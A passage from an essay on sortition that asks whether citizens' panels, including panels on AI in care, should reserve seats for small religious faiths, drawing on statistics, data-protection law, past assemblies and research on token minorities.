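It also proves that any decision rule needs at least on the order of m/ε² members to guarantee this. Halving the tolerated error therefore takes roughly four times as many people. The formula does not include population size, so a panel for Germany does not need to be larger than one for Belgium.

The theorem gives a rate of growth but no panel sizes. Estimating the population's average cost for one fixed proposal is a simpler problem for which sizes can be calculated. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of random samples, guarantees an error of at most ε with 95% probability if the panel has at least 3.69/(2ε²) members. This guarantee requires 185 members for an error of at most 0.1, 738 for 0.05, and more than 18,000 for 0.01. Typical errors are smaller than these limits.

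A faith with 1% of the population can change the average by at most 0.01, even if all its members move from perfect contentment to the worst outcome. This is a tenth of the error that the inequality allows on a panel of 185. By this standard, a panel with no Buddhists is hardly any worse at finding the decision that suits the population best, and organisers who want better decisions should spend their money on more seats in general.

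Redman adds that his panels adopt a proposal only if at least 80% of members support it. If half the population supported a proposal and nobody changed their mind, fewer than one in 80,000 random panels of 50 would reach that threshold. Spada and Peixoto object that panel members do change their minds, and that who is on the panel affects how. They say one would have to repeat the assembly many times with different members and average the results, or start with a larger sample, to learn what the population would decide after deliberating.

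An average also doesn't show who bears the burden. For example, a panel might choose between two rules for the use of robots in nursing homes. Under rule A, everyone's burden is 0.10. Under rule B, the burden is 0.08 for 99% of people but 1.00, the maximum, for the remaining 1%, because the rule makes personal care impossible for them to accept. The average burden under rule B is lower, at 0.089, so a panel that chooses it has made no error by this standard.

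Brustle and colleagues have a separate test of fairness, called the core. A budget passes if no group could take its proportional share of the money and spend it so that all its members were better off. They show that a budget that passes for the panel probably also passes for the population, but only with an allowance of ε in the size of a group's share. A group smaller than ε therefore gets no protection. To protect a faith of 1%, ε would have to be below 0.01, which makes 1/ε² alone more than 10,000. The test is also about dividing money, and a rule on who may wash a patient cannot be divided that way.

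The model also assumes that the panel minimises the costs its own members bear. Real members may care what happens to other people, if they find out about it. If learning what rule B does to the 1% raised everyone else's cost from 0.08 to 0.092, rule A would win. One member of the faith might cause that change by describing the problem, even though she has only one vote in a hundred. The statistical argument shows that a small faith's votes rarely affect the result, but it cannot rule out that its members' knowledge matters. A witness could perhaps supply the same knowledge, which would leave the case for the lottery intact.

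### Religion as protected data

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include religious and philosophical beliefs, ethnic origin, political opinions and health. Britain kept the article after it left the EU.

The most obvious exception is explicit consent. Volunteers must agree to a stated purpose, such as balancing the panel by religion, and be free to refuse or to withdraw later. According to the regulation's preamble, consent is unlikely to be free when there is a clear imbalance of power, especially if a public authority is asking. That could apply to a ministry that runs its own panel. An optional question with a "prefer not to say" answer would reduce the problem, as would deleting the answers after selection. Other exceptions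 cover research, statistics and matters of substantial public interest, with conditions. British law, for instance, lets organisations process data on religion to monitor equality of opportunity, but not to make decisions about a particular person. Counting the faiths on a finished panel is therefore easier than selecting by faith.

Organisers often collect such data. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Who took part in the Citizens' Jury?* explains that all applicants had to answer demographic and attitudinal questions when they signed up, including questions about ethnicity and disability, which both involve data that Article 9 protects. The law can explain why organisers handle a question on religion carefully, but not why they ask about ethnicity and leave religion out.

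Two practical difficulties remain. If volunteers skipped a question on religion as often as people in England and Wales did in the 2021 census, a pool of 147 would include about nine people of unknown religion, compared with one or two from a faith of 1%. Publishing a breakdown by religion could also reveal a juror's faith. Several rows in the Nuffield tables contain a single person, and some jurors later spoke to the media. A row for one Jewish juror, next to rows for region and age, might let readers work out which juror was Jewish.

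### The assisted-dying jury in England

The Nuffield jury is a good test of the lottery view because religion bears on its question. It was smaller than most panels. The Sortition Foundation, which handled recruitment, drew 34 of the 147 volunteers so that about 30 would remain. Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Citizens' Jury*, a summary of the recruitment data, lists targets for age, gender, ethnicity, education, disability, region, local deprivation and attitude to assisted dying. There was no target for religion, although the organisers provided a prayer room.

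The organisers set minimum targets for ethnic minorities, disabled people and attitudes to assisted dying, so that minority views would not be underrepresented. They took the distribution of attitudes from a survey of about 2,000 people in February 2024. The last two columns show jurors' views at the start, not how they voted.

| Should assisted dying be legal? | Survey | Proportional share of 34 | Recruited (34) | At final workshop (28) |
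|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 7.1% | 2.4 | 3 | 2 |
| Somewhat disagree | 7.5% | 2.6 | 3 | 3 |
| Neither | 11.8% | 4.0 | 4 | 4 |
| Somewhat agree | 34.6% | 11.8 | 11 | 7 |
| Strongly agree | 34.4% | 11.7 | 11 | 10 |
| Don't know | 4.6% | 1.6 | 2 | 2 |

The published percentages for the two groups of supporters imply 12 and 10 recruits instead of 11 and 11. Either way, the minimum for opponents worked. Opponents made up 15% of survey respondents and 18% of the jury, both when it was recruited and when it ended.

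The Society for the Protection of Unborn Children, which opposes legalisation, complained in *Citizens' jury that backed assisted suicide law not "impartial", campaigners warn* that the jury was heavily weighted from the start, because ten members strongly agreed with legalisation and only two strongly disagreed. But that ratio almost exactly matches the one in the survey. The Society was in effect objecting to proportional representation of opinions, which shows that even an accurate quota needs a political defence.

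The minimums for ethnicity and disability were harder to maintain. Four of the 34 recruits withdrew before the jury began, and two more were ill at the end. Jurors from Asian, Black and other minority ethnic groups still held a quarter of the seats at the final workshop, well above their share of the population, so the jury met its broad target, but both jurors from mixed or multiple ethnic groups were missing. Disabled people fell from eight of the 34 to four of the 28, or 14%, compared with 24% of the population. Both of those whose disability limited them a lot were absent, although many of the worries about the jury's question were about pressure on disabled people.

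If six of 34 people leave at random, a given person has an 18% chance of leaving, and the chance that both members of a given pair leave is only 2.7%. Losing two whole pairs was therefore unlikely, unless the pairs overlapped or some people were more prone to illness than others. At the same rate of loss, a small faith's only seat would be empty at the final vote on almost one panel in five.

Muslims are too numerous in England to count as a small faith, but a random draw would put about as many of them on a jury of 34 as it would members of a 2% faith on a panel of 110. The jury would include about two Muslims on average and none in 10% of draws. The ethnicity target probably improved those odds. According to Hopkins and colleagues, Muslims were less likely than others to favour legalisation in the first survey, and people with no religion were more likely to. The survey was too small to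 measure opinion in the smallest faiths precisely, since a faith of 1% would have about 20 respondents and a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

In the final vote, 20 jurors wanted the law changed, seven did not and one was undecided. Two more opponents would have made it 20 to nine. The defenders of the lottery are therefore right that a few extra believers would not have changed the outcome.

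In a second survey, the 277 people who opposed a change explained why in their own words. Religious reasons were the most common, at 22%, just ahead of a general belief that assisted dying is wrong and the belief that life is sacred. By contrast, the report's summary of the jury's most important reasons against a change lists weak safeguards, the devaluing of life, criteria that keep expanding, and money taken from palliative care, none of which is explicitly religious. But jurors did include "conscience and faith" among the eight principles in their joint statement, and one told the evaluator that an imam's testimony had affected their thinking (Leah Holmes Consulting, *Evaluation of a Citizens' Jury and survey process*, 2025).

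Some jurors may have been religious without giving religious reasons. People often choose arguments that others can accept, and opponents in the second survey did the same when they rated seven reasons. They gave safeguards 8.2 out of 10 and religious or moral beliefs 7.4, the lowest score. But the quota on attitudes could not have ensured that anyone made the religious case. Five of the 28 jurors at the final workshop had begun as opponents. If each had a 22% chance of giving a religious reason, as in the survey, there was a 29% chance that none of them would give one.

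A quota on religion would not have guaranteed that anyone raised those reasons either. A Muslim juror might have supported the change, or opposed it because of the safeguards. But she would have been able to say which reasons mattered to people she knew, while an opponent recruited only for his opinion might not have known.

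## The case for reserved seats: one member or several

Supporters of reserved seats mainly want a panel to gain knowledge of that kind. They would guarantee a group a minimum number of seats whatever its share of the population, but they disagree about how many. Some think one person is enough to bring the group's perspective to the panel. Others expect a lone member to keep quiet, or to face stereotypes when she speaks, so they would reserve several seats.

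### What one person can bring

In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, Mansbridge (1999) asked when disadvantaged groups need representatives whose own lives resemble theirs. Her examples are mostly women and Black Americans in elected legislatures, so applying her argument to a faith on a panel chosen by lot takes some extra steps. One step is easy because she counts shared experience as well as visible characteristics. A former farmer can represent farmers in this sense, and a practising Sikh could represent Sikhs.

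She distinguishes between voting and discussion in a legislature. When members vote on a conflict of interests, each interest should carry weight in proportion to the number of people who have it. When they discuss, they are trying to find out which policies are good for everyone and which would hurt somebody. Whether a fact or perspective comes up then matters much more than how many people raise it, so in theory one person is enough.

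Mansbridge illustrates this with left-handed people, whose perspective is relevant to the design of surgical instruments but not to most other subjects. Similarly, many observant Jews do not operate electrical devices on the Sabbath, so a care robot that reacts to every movement in a room could cause them difficulty. One person could explain this to a panel in two minutes, and a second would add little by explaining it again.

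Mansbridge thinks a discussion needs someone from every group that might add relevant information or insight. The list of faiths can therefore vary with the panel's question, which partly answers the complaint that any such list is arbitrary. But organisers have to guess beforehand which groups to include, and a new technology makes guessing harder. Mansbridge also thinks shared experience is especially valuable when interests are "uncrystallized", meaning that an issue is too new for parties and candidates to have taken positions on it. Nobody can then look up what a group wants, so a representative has to react to proposals as they come. AI in nursing homes is a good example, because most congregations have probably never discussed care chatbots.

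One of Mansbridge's cases comes from the United States Senate, which has 100 members. In 1993 Carol Moseley-Braun was its only Black member. Another senator, Jesse Helms, attached to an unrelated bill an amendment renewing the United Daughters of the Confederacy's patent on a design that featured the Confederate flag. Moseley-Braun objected and changed enough senators' minds to defeat the amendment, which Mansbridge believes would otherwise have passed unnoticed. A faith with 1% of the population and one seat on a panel of 100 would be just as outnumbered. But Moseley-Braun was a professional politician with a public platform, and a panel member who has never spoken at a meeting before has neither advantage.

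The political theorist Anne Phillips calls this approach "the politics of presence". As Mansbridge reports her argument, sympathetic outsiders are a poor substitute because people advocate their own concerns more vigorously than others do on their behalf. Phillips also argues that political parties package ideas in ways that exclude some of them, and that new representatives can widen the range of policies under discussion. A panel has no parties, but its organisers can leave ideas out in much the same way when they write the briefing and choose the experts. These arguments don't establish how many representatives are needed. Mansbridge cites Phillips for the view that discussion in principle needs only one representative of a perspective, although the essay in The Conversation used her work to argue for several.

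### Two added seats in British Columbia

The organisers of the British Columbia Citizens' Assembly set a minimum number of Aboriginal members in 2003, after they had drawn the assembly's members. The assembly was to review how the Canadian province elects its politicians. When staff telephoned the 158 members to ask about Aboriginal ancestry, they found one who had it, a woman who had recently discovered her Métis roots. The chair, Jack Blaney, asked the provincial cabinet for two more members and got them, according to the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform's *Citizens' Assembly request approved* (2003).

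Blaney said that the assembly did not fairly represent "our traditional Aboriginal communities", with whom British Columbians were building new partnerships. He also said that a clear Aboriginal presence was fundamental if people were to see the assembly as credible, fair and working in good faith, as they had to. The organisers' explanation, *Why did the Assembly expand to 160 members?* (2003), says that the Aboriginal perspective had been "glaringly absent".

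They kept the draw random. They wrote to the people who had attended a selection meeting and put their names forward but had not been chosen, and asked any who were Aboriginal to volunteer again. On 22 December they put the names of those who replied into a hat and drew one man and one woman.

Nobody lost a seat, because the assembly grew to 160. Aboriginal volunteers got a second chance that others lacked, an inequality of the kind that defenders of the lottery object to, but it probably corrected a larger inequality in the other direction. Aboriginal people were about 4% of the province's population in the 2001 census, so their proportional share was six or seven seats, more than they had even with the two extra members. If each of the original 158 seats had gone to a randomly chosen resident, a group of that size would have had only about a 1% chance of getting one seat or none.

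A small faith can be left off a panel by chance. Organisers could correct this by drawing the panel, asking members their religion and adding seats where needed. For a faith that makes up 1% of the population, guaranteeing at least one member would require an extra seat on 37% of panels of 100. Guaranteeing at least three would require one or more extra seats on 92% of them.

A later assembly in the same province set its minimums in advance. From 2024 to 2025, the 48 residents in the Victoria Saanich Citizens' Assembly considered whether their two neighbouring municipalities should merge. The assembly's lottery plan, *Representation Model*, calculates from the census that Indigenous residents are due two seats, then sets a minimum of four and no maximum. It does not explain why the minimum is four.

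The plan also covers a group whose situation is closer to that of a small faith, people who describe their gender as something other than man or woman. They were due less than one seat, but the plan recommends four and allows two to six.

The panel seems to have fallen short of both minimums. Participedia, an online collection of case studies on public participation, reports two Indigenous members and one non-binary member among the 48. These figures may not be exact, because the counts by ethnic background add up to 50, not 48. The planners had said they would reconsider the ranges after counting the responses, so they may have lowered the minimums. Or too few people from these groups may have come forward, although more than 300 residents responded to the invitation.

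The main precedents concern Indigenous peoples, whose claim rests partly on grounds that a small faith may lack. They lived in the territory before the present state existed, and many have treaty rights or govern themselves. When Blaney spoke of partnerships, he meant relations between communities with a shared and difficult history. A recent convert to Buddhism in Bristol has no comparable claim on an English panel. But a small faith can use the rest of the argument from British Columbia, that a missing perspective weakens the discussion and makes outsiders trust the result less.

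Mansbridge proposes a more general test. She asks whether a group has fewer seats than chance would produce, whether its members consider themselves able to represent themselves, and whether dominant groups have ever deliberately made it difficult or illegal for them to do so. Some faiths have a strong case on the third criterion. Britain, for example, kept practising Jews out of the House of Commons until 1858. But on a panel chosen by lot, most small faiths fail the first criterion, because chance alone can easily leave them without a seat, unless their members volunteer less often than other people.

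In a footnote, she allows an exception, which she takes from the philosopher Will Kymlicka. A group may have a single "threshold" representative if a proportional distribution would leave a useful perspective unrepresented. A faith that is due half a seat is in that position, so the exception supports a minimum of one member.

### Why one may be too few

Mansbridge thinks one representative is often not enough in practice. Several people can together develop ideas that none would have had alone, especially ideas that go against prevailing opinion. A disadvantaged group may need what she calls a critical mass before its members will state a minority position and others will believe it is sincere and widely held. Legislatures also do much of their work in committees, and one person cannot sit on all of them. Most important, in her view, members of every group disagree with one another, and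 a few individuals cannot easily show the range of their views.

A panel divides its work among tables instead of committees. A lone Buddhist at EPFL's assembly would have worked closely with about seven others at her table, while the other four tables wrote their drafts without her. More Buddhist members would help, but two of them could either sit together for company or cover two tables, not both.

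Mansbridge describes a case in which one person may have been too few. An official commission on the status of women in Illinois had 16 members, one of them a Black woman, when it debated a sexual assault bill that required a man accused of rape to show that the woman had consented. Black women had particular reasons to hesitate over such a change, including the history of lynching and racism in the police. Mansbridge could not tell whether, or how deeply, the commission had discussed those reasons. The case is suggestive at most, since nobody knows what a second Black member would have changed.

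Her conclusion also doesn't go far enough to support a high floor. She writes that disadvantaged groups often need the full representation that proportionality allows, but she does not ask for more. For a faith with 1% of the population, that means three seats on a panel of 300 but only one on a panel of 100. Anyone who wants three on the smaller panel has to argue that a better discussion justifies departing from proportion. They can reply that proportion matters to Mansbridge mainly when members vote on conflicting interests, and that two extra votes among 100 will rarely decide what an advisory panel recommends. This reply is reasonable if three members improve the discussion much more than one does.

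### Kanter's tokens

The belief that they do owes a lot to the American sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter. In *Some Effects of Proportions on Group Life* (1977), she drew on her fieldwork in a large industrial corporation, where women were entering jobs that men had always held. She argued that the relative numbers of two kinds of people in a group shape how they treat each other, and she distinguished four types of group. In *From a Small to a Large Minority* (1988), the Danish political scientist Dahlerup took the boundaries between these types from Kanter's work, and the table converts them into seats.

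| Type of group | Minority's share | What Kanter expected | On a panel of 60 | At a table of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | None | One culture dominates | 0 | 0 |
| Skewed | Up to 15% | Minority members are tokens | 1–9 | 1 |
| Tilted | About 15–40% | They can form alliances and start to affect the group's culture | 10–23 | 2–3 |
| Balanced | About 40–50% | Individual and structural factors matter more than a person's category | 24–30 | 4 |

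Kanter described three pressures on tokens. The first is visibility. Because tokens stand out, they get more than their share of attention, and others read their mistakes as evidence about everyone like them. The second is polarization, in which the majority exaggerate their differences from the token, become more conscious of what they share with each other, and draw the boundary of their group more firmly. The third is assimilation, in which others distort what they see of the token until it fits a stereotype, and she ends up in the role that goes with it.

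These pressures could arise on a panel. For example, a Muslim woman at a table on military AI might ask one sharp question about drones, and the others might remember nothing else about her. They might start to say "we" in a way that leaves her out. Later, they might ask her opinion on halal food, although she works in insurance and came to talk about automated claims.

There is less evidence for Kanter's theory than its fame suggests. In *Tokens in the Tower*, Hewstone, Crisp and colleagues (2006) looked for the same three pressures among women and men in universities and found that the proportion of each sex had few effects. Kanter also thought that tokens come under pressure to keep their distance from others in their own group. If she is right, a second believer may avoid the first, which is a problem for those who want a higher minimum number of seats.

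Whether the theory covers religion depends on what causes the pressures. Kanter concluded that they came from the women's small numbers, not their sex, so members of any rare category should experience them. On that view, her account applies to a small faith almost without change. Dahlerup disagrees, arguing that a group's standing in society affects how its members are treated inside an organisation. She cites male nurses, who often do well in their careers despite being a small minority at work. If she is right, a Quaker and a Muslim who each hold the only seat for their faith on an American panel are in different positions, because most people would treat the Quaker as a slightly unusual member of the majority.

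Kanter's percentages give little support to a floor of three on the panel as a whole. A faith needs ten of the 60 seats to leave the skewed range, which is about 17 times the share due to a faith of 1%. At a table of eight, two members make up 25% of the group and three make up 37.5%, so the percentages support a floor of several only if the members sit together. The percentages also give an odd result in very small groups. One believer at a table of six makes up 17% and no longer counts as a token, though she is still the only member of her faith there, just as she would be at a table of eight.

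### The thirty per cent story

Kanter expected gradual change as a minority grew. The idea of a sudden change at a particular size came from nuclear physics, where the critical mass is the amount of material needed to start a chain reaction. By the 1980s, politicians and feminists were applying the phrase to women in politics, usually with a figure of 30%. Dahlerup examined the idea in the Nordic countries, where women by then held between a quarter and a third of the seats in parliaments and local councils. She used interviews with 28 women politicians, her own questionnaires to parties and their women's organisations, and other researchers' surveys of councillors.

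She found that open resistance to women politicians had almost disappeared, and that stereotypes had weakened as many different kinds of women entered politics. But she could not tie these changes to 30% or any other figure, or separate the effect of numbers from wider changes in society. Even the first woman in an all-male group changed how its members behaved, while the few local councils with a majority of women had not fundamentally changed politics. In seven Norwegian municipalities where women held roughly 20 to 30% of the seats, 51% of the women councillors still felt that people valued women's opinions less than men's.

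Dahlerup concluded that researchers should look for critical acts instead of a critical mass. She meant deliberate steps that improve a minority's position, such as introducing quotas. On a panel, one determined member could do this, for example, by successfully asking to hear a witness from her faith or to add a question that the organisers had left out.

Many readers took the opposite lesson from her. Childs and Krook (2008), in *Critical Mass Theory and Women's Political Representation*, reread Kanter and Dahlerup and found that later scholars had often misconstrued both. Childs and Krook (2009) then shifted their focus from the number of women to "critical actors", people who start initiatives on behalf of women and may do so even when few women are present. A lottery cannot select for the willingness to start such initiatives. But if most people lack it, several members are more likely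 than one to include someone who has it, so numbers can still matter despite this criticism of fixed thresholds.

Dahlerup later wrote, in an essay in *Do Women Represent Women?* (Grey, Tremblay and Dahlerup, 2006), that the theory had become a story with a life of its own. Campaigners cited 30% in support of quotas, and women politicians cited it to explain why they had not achieved more. She still thought numbers mattered, but that they had more effect on whether members of a minority can do their work as they wish than on the policies a body adopts. The same distinction applies to panels. Two more opponents of assisted dying would not have changed the English jury's result, but a second believer on a panel could make it easier for the first to say what she thinks.

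Sandra Grey's essay in the same collection suggests that different goals may need different numbers. She studied debates in New Zealand's parliament from 1970 onwards and found that members discussed child care and parental leave more after women's share of the seats passed 15% in 1984. Once women held about 30%, hostility to feminism increased, and women members became less willing to say they spoke for women. Grey and colleagues do not attribute either change to numbers alone. Much depended on which party was in government and what its members believed.

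### A share, a headcount or a disagreement

People who ask for a critical mass of some group can mean very different things, and the difference decides how many seats they need.

If these thresholds refer to a share of the whole panel, small faiths cannot meet them. Thirty per cent of a panel of 100 is 30 seats, so the four small faiths named in the census of England and Wales would need 120 seats between them. Even 15% each would give 60 seats to people who make up 3.6% of the population. A percentage target is workable only at individual tables.

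A headcount, often of two or three, requires far fewer seats. It rests on the idea that people are braver in company, whatever the size of the body. Justice Blackmun relied on a similar idea in *Ballew* when he counted the juries with at least two minority members. In New Zealand, the women of the conservative National Party began to hold their own formal meetings once there were eight of them in parliament. The theory doesn't establish that three is the right number for a panel. Experiments with small groups are a better guide to whether adding a third person to two makes much difference.

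The last option is to reserve enough seats for the other panel members to see that believers disagree. The number needed depends on how evenly the faith is divided on the question. If organisers pick its members at random, the chance that at least one comes from each side is 1 − a^m − b^m, where m is the number of members picked and a and b are the shares of the two sides.

| Members of the faith | Split 50:50 | Split 80:20 | Split 90:10 |
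|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 32% | 18% |
| 3 | 75% | 48% | 27% |
| 5 | 94% | 67% | 41% |
| 8 | 99% | 83% | 57% |

If a faith is evenly split on a question, three members will usually include both views. If only a fifth of the faith holds one of the views, three members are slightly more likely than not to miss it, and organisers need 14 for a 95% chance of including both. Organisers could choose members from known branches, such as Sunni and Shia Islam, but members may not divide along those lines on a question about AI.

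Visible disagreement also helps counter essentialism, which Mansbridge considers the greatest drawback of reserving seats. Essentialism is the assumption that all members of a group share an essential nature that nobody else can have. Reserving one Hindu seat tends to encourage the idea that any Hindu will do. Two Hindus who argue with each other about care robots would weaken that idea more than three who agree.

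### What the panel is for

The right kind of diversity also depends on a panel's purpose. A panel that aims to meet Fishkin's standard, which is to decide as the whole population would after deliberating, should match the population as closely as it can. Giving a faith more seats than its share makes the match worse, but the harm is limited. If a faith with 1% of the population has three members on a panel of 100, the two extra seats can shift a percentage by at most two points, and organisers can allow for that when they report the results.

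Other panels look for concerns that experts and officials have missed. For them, whether somebody raises a concern matters much more than how common it is in the population, which favours one member from each of many faiths. When a panel writes its own recommendations, a concern also has to survive several rounds of drafting. This favours several members from each faith, because a lone member who mentions a problem on the first weekend may be ill on the last one, or give up when the draft comes back without her point.

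EPFL's assembly combined these last two purposes. Members' votes would carry more weight on Frazier's proposed council than on an advisory panel, which strengthens the case for keeping seats close to proportional.

Suppose organisers have nine seats to reserve on a panel of 100. If by diversity they mean as many outlooks as possible, they should give one seat each to nine faiths. If they mean hearing from people whom the rest of society tends to ignore, they might give three seats each to the three faiths that face the most hostility. Neither plan is more diverse in every sense. The second can also be justified as fair. Where insecure housing or fear of officials keeps people off the address lists that organisers use, a random draw from those lists doesn't give everyone an equal chance, and some over-recruitment only corrects for that.

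### Faiths that nobody can see

The tokens Kanter studied and the politicians Dahlerup studied could not hide that they were women. A turban likewise shows that a man is Sikh, but many other believers can choose whether to tell the rest of the panel about their faith.

Members who keep their faith private avoid the extra attention and the stereotypes. They may also hold back anything that would give them away, and then the panel learns nothing from their presence. Three Buddhists on a panel of 100 might attend every weekend without discovering one another, so the organisers would have met their target without giving any of them company. Organisers could ask each of them in private whether they would like to meet, but should not announce anyone's religion. In Pakistan, for example, where the law allows the death penalty for blasphemy, publicly reserving a seat for a non-believer would endanger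 whoever took it.

Blaney's concern for credibility is harder to satisfy when outsiders can't see the characteristic. They can trust that a panel includes a Buddhist only if the organisers say so, and if there is only one, journalists and colleagues may try to work out who it is. With three Buddhists on the panel, the same statement reveals less about each of them.

Where a faith is visible, it often overlaps with ethnicity. Other members who talk over a Sikh man may be reacting to his skin colour or accent as much as to his religion. Research on race could then be a fairly good guide to his experience, but it would be much less useful for understanding that of a white convert to the same faith.

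Religion, unlike gender, also comes with doctrine. A panel can learn what a church teaches about the end of life from a book or a priest, but a member is more useful for learning how people live with that teaching. Someone who left the faith at 16 may tick the same box on a form as a member and know little about the doctrine or how people live with it.

Dahlerup writes that women politicians had to prove both that they were just like men and that electing women made a difference. Someone who holds a seat reserved for her faith faces similar demands, to be an ordinary citizen and to have something distinctive to say. She can reject the second demand more easily than most women politicians could. A Hindu who never goes to a temple may truthfully say that religion has no bearing on her views about AI. If a third of a faith's volunteers are non-practising like her, reserving one seat leaves a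 33% chance that the panel has no practising member of that faith. Reserving two seats lowers the chance to 11%, and reserving three lowers it to about 4%.

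## What research shows about one minority member and several

A reserved seat improves a panel's discussion only if the person in it speaks, is listened to and has some influence on what the others think. The research is fairly encouraging about how a majority responds to minority members, but less so about whether those members get to speak. Nearly all of this work concerns ethnicity, race or gender, and very little of it compares one minority member with several.

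### What minority members do to the majority

In February 2001 about 390 people spent a weekend in Canberra discussing reconciliation between Aboriginal and other Australians. This was a Deliberative Poll, a format devised by James Fishkin. Organisers survey a random sample, bring many of those surveyed together to talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Participants do not write joint recommendations, which is the main difference from a citizens' panel.

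Indigenous people made up 2.5% of the population by Participedia's figure, so proportional selection would have produced about ten Indigenous participants. The organisers recruited about fifty. They left some of the groups discussing reconciliation without any Aboriginal members, and randomly assigned the other participants to groups with or without them.

Kim, Fishkin and Luskin (2018) analysed the answers of 339 non-Aboriginal participants, just over half of whom were in mixed groups, in *Intergroup Contact in Deliberative Contexts*. On a scale from 0 to 1, and allowing for earlier attitudes, people from the mixed groups ended 0.08 higher than the others in their support for formally acknowledging past wrongs. Their support for teaching Aboriginal history in schools and for government assistance was only 0.01 and 0.03 higher, differences that chance could easily produce. Support for both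 was already high before the weekend, at 0.83 and 0.76, so it had less room to rise.

A difference of 0.08 is about a third of one step on the five-point scale that participants used. It is as if having Aboriginal people in the group had moved one person in three up a step, for example from neutral to agreement. Average support for acknowledgement rose from 0.57 to 0.72 over the weekend, but much of that rise had other causes. If both kinds of group started with the same average support, it rose by about 0.19 in the mixed groups and 0.11 in the groups without Aboriginal members, who had also read the briefing and could question an Aboriginal senator.

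Neither Kim and colleagues nor Participedia gives the number of Aboriginal people in each group, but their figures allow an estimate. Participedia reports groups of fifteen people, with ten groups mixed and fifteen not. That cannot be right if, as Kim and colleagues report, 185 non-Aboriginal participants were in mixed groups, because ten groups of fifteen hold only 150 people. If the numbers are reversed, so that fifteen groups were mixed and ten were not, the figures are consistent, and each group has between 15 and 16 people. The 51 Aboriginal participants then average 3.4 per mixed group, or just over a fifth of its members. So the Australian result probably compares groups with about three minority members to groups with none, and a single member might have had less effect.

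Bulgaria's Deliberative Poll of April 2007, on policy towards the Roma, came closer to testing a lone member. The organisers assigned everyone to groups at random, which left some groups without any Roma. Of the 230 non-Roma participants, 189 had at least one Roma person in their group and 41 had none. Those in mixed groups finished 0.10 higher in support for helping people in illegal housing than those in groups without Roma. Kim and colleagues treat this as a quasi-experiment because nobody planned the comparison. The 41 people would also fill only about three groups.

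Only 25 Roma took part. If the groups had about fifteen members each, there were 17 groups, and random assignment would typically put exactly one Roma person in about six of them, two or more in about seven and none in the rest. The poll's records may therefore allow a comparison between groups with one Roma member and groups with several, although Kim and colleagues did not make it. The comparison would be too small to settle much, because with that many people in each set of groups, only a difference of at least about 0.12 could be detected reliably, and the whole effect of having any Roma member was 0.10.

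The Australian data give some idea of why opinions moved. People in the mixed groups became more likely to see Aboriginal Australians as worse off in health, housing, work and other respects, and those who saw this disadvantage gave all three policies more support. The mixed groups did only slightly better on a short quiz about Aboriginal history, and quiz scores were not clearly related to views on policy. According to Participedia, the organisers credited first-hand stories of disadvantage. That is plausible, but Kim and colleagues had no transcripts, so they could not check what anyone had said.

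Both polls were about the minority itself, which limits what they can show about a panel on AI. Most sessions on AI give a Sikh member no reason to describe life as a Sikh. The apparent mechanism also depends on the minority being disadvantaged, and not every small faith is. Other members may learn a lot about a prosperous, well-regarded congregation without becoming more willing to accommodate it.

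*The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2010) involves numbers much closer to those of a small faith. It uses the records of more than 700 felony trials in two Florida counties. For each trial, the judge and lawyers selected a jury, usually of six, from a pool of a few dozen residents. Chance largely determined who was in the pool on a given day. Few residents were Black, so well over a third of the pools had no Black member, and most of the rest had only one or two. The chances are similar for a faith with 1% of the population on a panel of 100.

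Juries from pools without a Black member convicted 81% of Black defendants and 66% of white ones, a gap reported in the paper as 16 percentage points. When the pool included at least one Black person, juries convicted 71% of Black defendants and 73% of white ones, and the gap disappeared.

The Florida jury study is the best evidence that one person can make a difference, but it doesn't show that anyone changed another person's mind. Lawyers strike people they distrust, so a Black resident in the jury pool can change who sits on the jury without serving on it. Black residents who did serve could block a verdict because Florida juries must be unanimous, a power that panel members don't have. Part of the gap in conviction rates also closed because juries convicted white defendants more often, which sympathy for Black defendants alone doesn't explain.

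Sommers (2006), in *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, studied the discussion itself. He showed mock juries of six a videotaped trial of a Black man accused of injuring white victims. Some juries were all white, and the others had four white members and two Black members. The Brown Daily Herald's *Diversity leads to more thorough group decision-making, study finds* (2006) reports 14 all-white juries and 15 mixed ones, while Gardella gives 15 of each. Sommers told Gardella in an interview that most participants had turned up for jury duty in Washtenaw County, Michigan, and the others had answered newspaper advertisements.

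The mixed juries exchanged a wider range of information, partly because white jurors cited more facts from the case when they sat with Black jurors. These white jurors also made fewer errors and were more lenient before the discussion began. About a third of them thought the defendant guilty, compared with half of the white jurors in all-white groups, so part of the effect did not depend on anything the Black jurors said. Perhaps people think more carefully when they expect to justify themselves to someone unlike them. The two kinds of jury reached similar verdicts.

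This kind of effect depends on people noticing who is in the room, and two Buddhists might go unnoticed where two Black jurors would not. The experiment also compared juries with two Black members to juries with none, so it doesn't show whether one would have been enough or three would have been better.

*Studies in Social Influence III* (Moscovici and Lage, 1976) reports an older laboratory experiment that compared a lone dissenter with a pair. People in small groups named the colour of blue slides while accomplices of the experimenters kept calling them green. About 10% of the other participants' answers were "green" when there were two accomplices, and about 1% when there was one. People can easily blame one odd answer on bad eyesight, but this is harder when a second person gives the same answer. But a panel member can also explain her view. She can describe why a care robot would be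 a problem for her mother, and nobody else on the panel may know enough to dismiss her concern.

### Whether minority members speak and are heard

None of these studies shows how the minority members themselves fared. Kim and colleagues left out the answers of the Aboriginal and Roma participants because there were too few for statistical tests, and they warn that a minority may experience such an event quite differently. Participedia describes an incident in Canberra, where a minister explained that the government had not apologised because it did not feel culpable for events in earlier years. An Aboriginal man asked why the government would not face its demons, and the moderator silenced him for speaking out of turn.

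The most careful experiment on who gets to talk concerns women. For *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) recruited 470 people at two sites in the United States and put them in 94 groups of five, with zero to five women in each. Each group had to choose the fairest rule for redistributing money that its members would later earn by correcting spelling mistakes. A roll of dice decided whether a majority was enough or the group had to be unanimous. The discussions lasted 25 minutes on average, and the researchers recorded each person on a separate track to measure exactly how long each one talked. An equal share would be 20% of the group's talking time.

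| Women in the group of five | Majority rule: each woman | Majority rule: each man | Unanimity: each woman | Unanimity: each man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
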